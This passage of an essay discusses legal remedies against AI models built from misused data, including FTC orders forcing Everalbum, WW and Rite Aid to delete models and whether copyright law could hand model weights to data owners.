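The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled people about its use of face recognition and had kept the photographs of users who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photographs and the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' pictures. The Commission obtained similar terms in 2022 from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app had collected children's data without parental consent, and in 2023 from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid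 over face recognition in its shops.

None of these orders relied on the idea that the users owned the models. They prevented the companies from keeping what they had gained by breaking the rules, much like the rule against deliberate takers in the whisky case. But that rule gives the whisky to the owner of the corn, whereas Everalbum's users got only the deletion.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have transferred a model's weights to the owners of its training data. Copyright law makes such a transfer conceivable. Under the English copyright statute of 1710, a pirate printer forfeited his books to the copyright owner, who had to turn them into waste paper. English judges can still give infringing copies to the copyright owner. American judges may order "other reasonable disposition" instead of destruction, and the congressional report on the statute lists delivery to the plaintiff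 as a possibility.

A judge who wanted to do this with weights would first have to find that they were copies, as the Munich court did and the English court did not. Even then, if a model had memorised songs by a thousand songwriters and the court gave the file to one of them, she couldn't duplicate it without copying the songs of the other 999.
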